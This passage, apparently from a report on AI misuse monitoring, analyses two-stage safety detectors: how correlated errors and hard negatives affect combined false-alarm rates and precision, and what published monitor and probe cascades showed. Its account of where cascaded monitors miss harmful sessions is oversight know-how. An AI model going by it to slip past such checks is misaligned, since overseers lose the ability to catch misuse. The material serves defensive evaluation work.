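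combined sensitivity = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

combined FPR = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

If 100 of 100,000 sessions are unsafe, the first detector flags 95 of them, along with 4,995 safe sessions. The second detector checks only these 5,090 sessions, about 5% of the total, and flags about 86 unsafe and 50 safe ones. The PPV of the two detectors together is 63%, compared with 8.3% for the second alone. However, using both misses about four or five more unsafe sessions and adds the cost of running the first detector.

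But independence is hard to achieve, and the safe sessions that the first detector flags may well look suspicious to the second one too. The important number is the second detector's FPR on the safe sessions that the first has already flagged:

| FPR of the second detector on the first one's false alarms | Combined FPR | False alarms in 100,000 sessions | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.05% | 50 | 63% |
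| 2% | 0.1% | 100 | 46% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 250 | 26% |
| 20% | 1% | 999 | 8% |

In the last row, every false alarm of the second detector is also a false alarm of the first, so the first saves computation but does not improve PPV. A correlation of only about 0.09 between the two detectors' false alarms is enough to produce the result in the third row.

Hard negatives alone can produce such a correlation. Suppose 2% of safe sessions involve security testing, and the first detector flags 80% of these and the second 30%. Both flag other safe sessions less often, so their overall FPRs are still 5% and 1%. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of session, the combined FPR is about 0.5%, ten times the earlier figure, and PPV falls from 63% to 15%. A company should therefore measure the second detector on safe sessions that the first has flagged, not on a random sample of all safe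 sessions.

Correlated misses raise the combined sensitivity when both detectors must flag a session. If the second detector misses every unsafe session that the first one misses, the combined sensitivity is 90%, compared with 85.5% if their errors are independent, because the detectors' misses cover fewer sessions in total. Correlated misses lower the sensitivity when a flag from either detector is enough. With independent errors, that arrangement would find 99.5% of unsafe sessions, at an FPR of almost 6%. If the misses overlap completely, it finds only the 95% that the better detector finds alone.

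Karne tested the either-flag arrangement with all 21 pairs of his seven monitors. In 15 pairs, the two monitors missed the same harmful requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent. The best single monitor missed 153 of 344 harmful requests that the protected model was willing to answer. The best pair missed 108, but it flagged 1.8% of benign prompts. When allowed that many false alarms, the best single monitor missed only 116, so almost all the apparent benefit of a second monitor came from the extra false alarms. When the combined false-alarm rate was limited to 1%, no pair did better than the best single monitor, and all seven together did worse, missing 184.

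### Which cases go to the second detector

In another common design, the first detector decides the clear cases itself and refers only the uncertain ones. This saves even more computation, but the second detector can no longer correct the first one's confident mistakes. Felicia and colleagues tested such a combination, with the pattern monitor first and GPT-4.1-mini second:

| Monitor | Sensitivity | FPR |
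|---|---|---|
| Pattern monitor alone | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Combination | 75.9% | 44.4% |

The combination did much worse than the language model alone on both measures. If it had flagged a session only when both monitors flagged it, its FPR could not have exceeded 5.6%, apart from random variation in the language model. The FPR reached 44.4% because the pattern monitor could flag a session without the language model checking it. The pattern monitor could also clear a session without that check, which explains how the combination missed more harmful sessions than either monitor did alone.

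Kramár and colleagues had better results with the same design, probably because their first stage was much more accurate. Their probe clears low-scoring prompts, flags high-scoring ones and passes the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it passed on about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone. Another version did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. They credit Cunningham, Peng and colleagues with studying similar combinations in 2025, and say their evidence that probes are a cheap way to detect misuse is promising.

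Using a probe saves computation because the model has already computed the internal states that the probe reads. The gain in accuracy is less certain, since the researchers warn of wide error bars. A lower weighted error also does not guarantee a high PPV when attacks are very rare. To estimate the PPV, a company would need the FPR of the whole combination on its own traffic, including the prompts that the probe alone flags.
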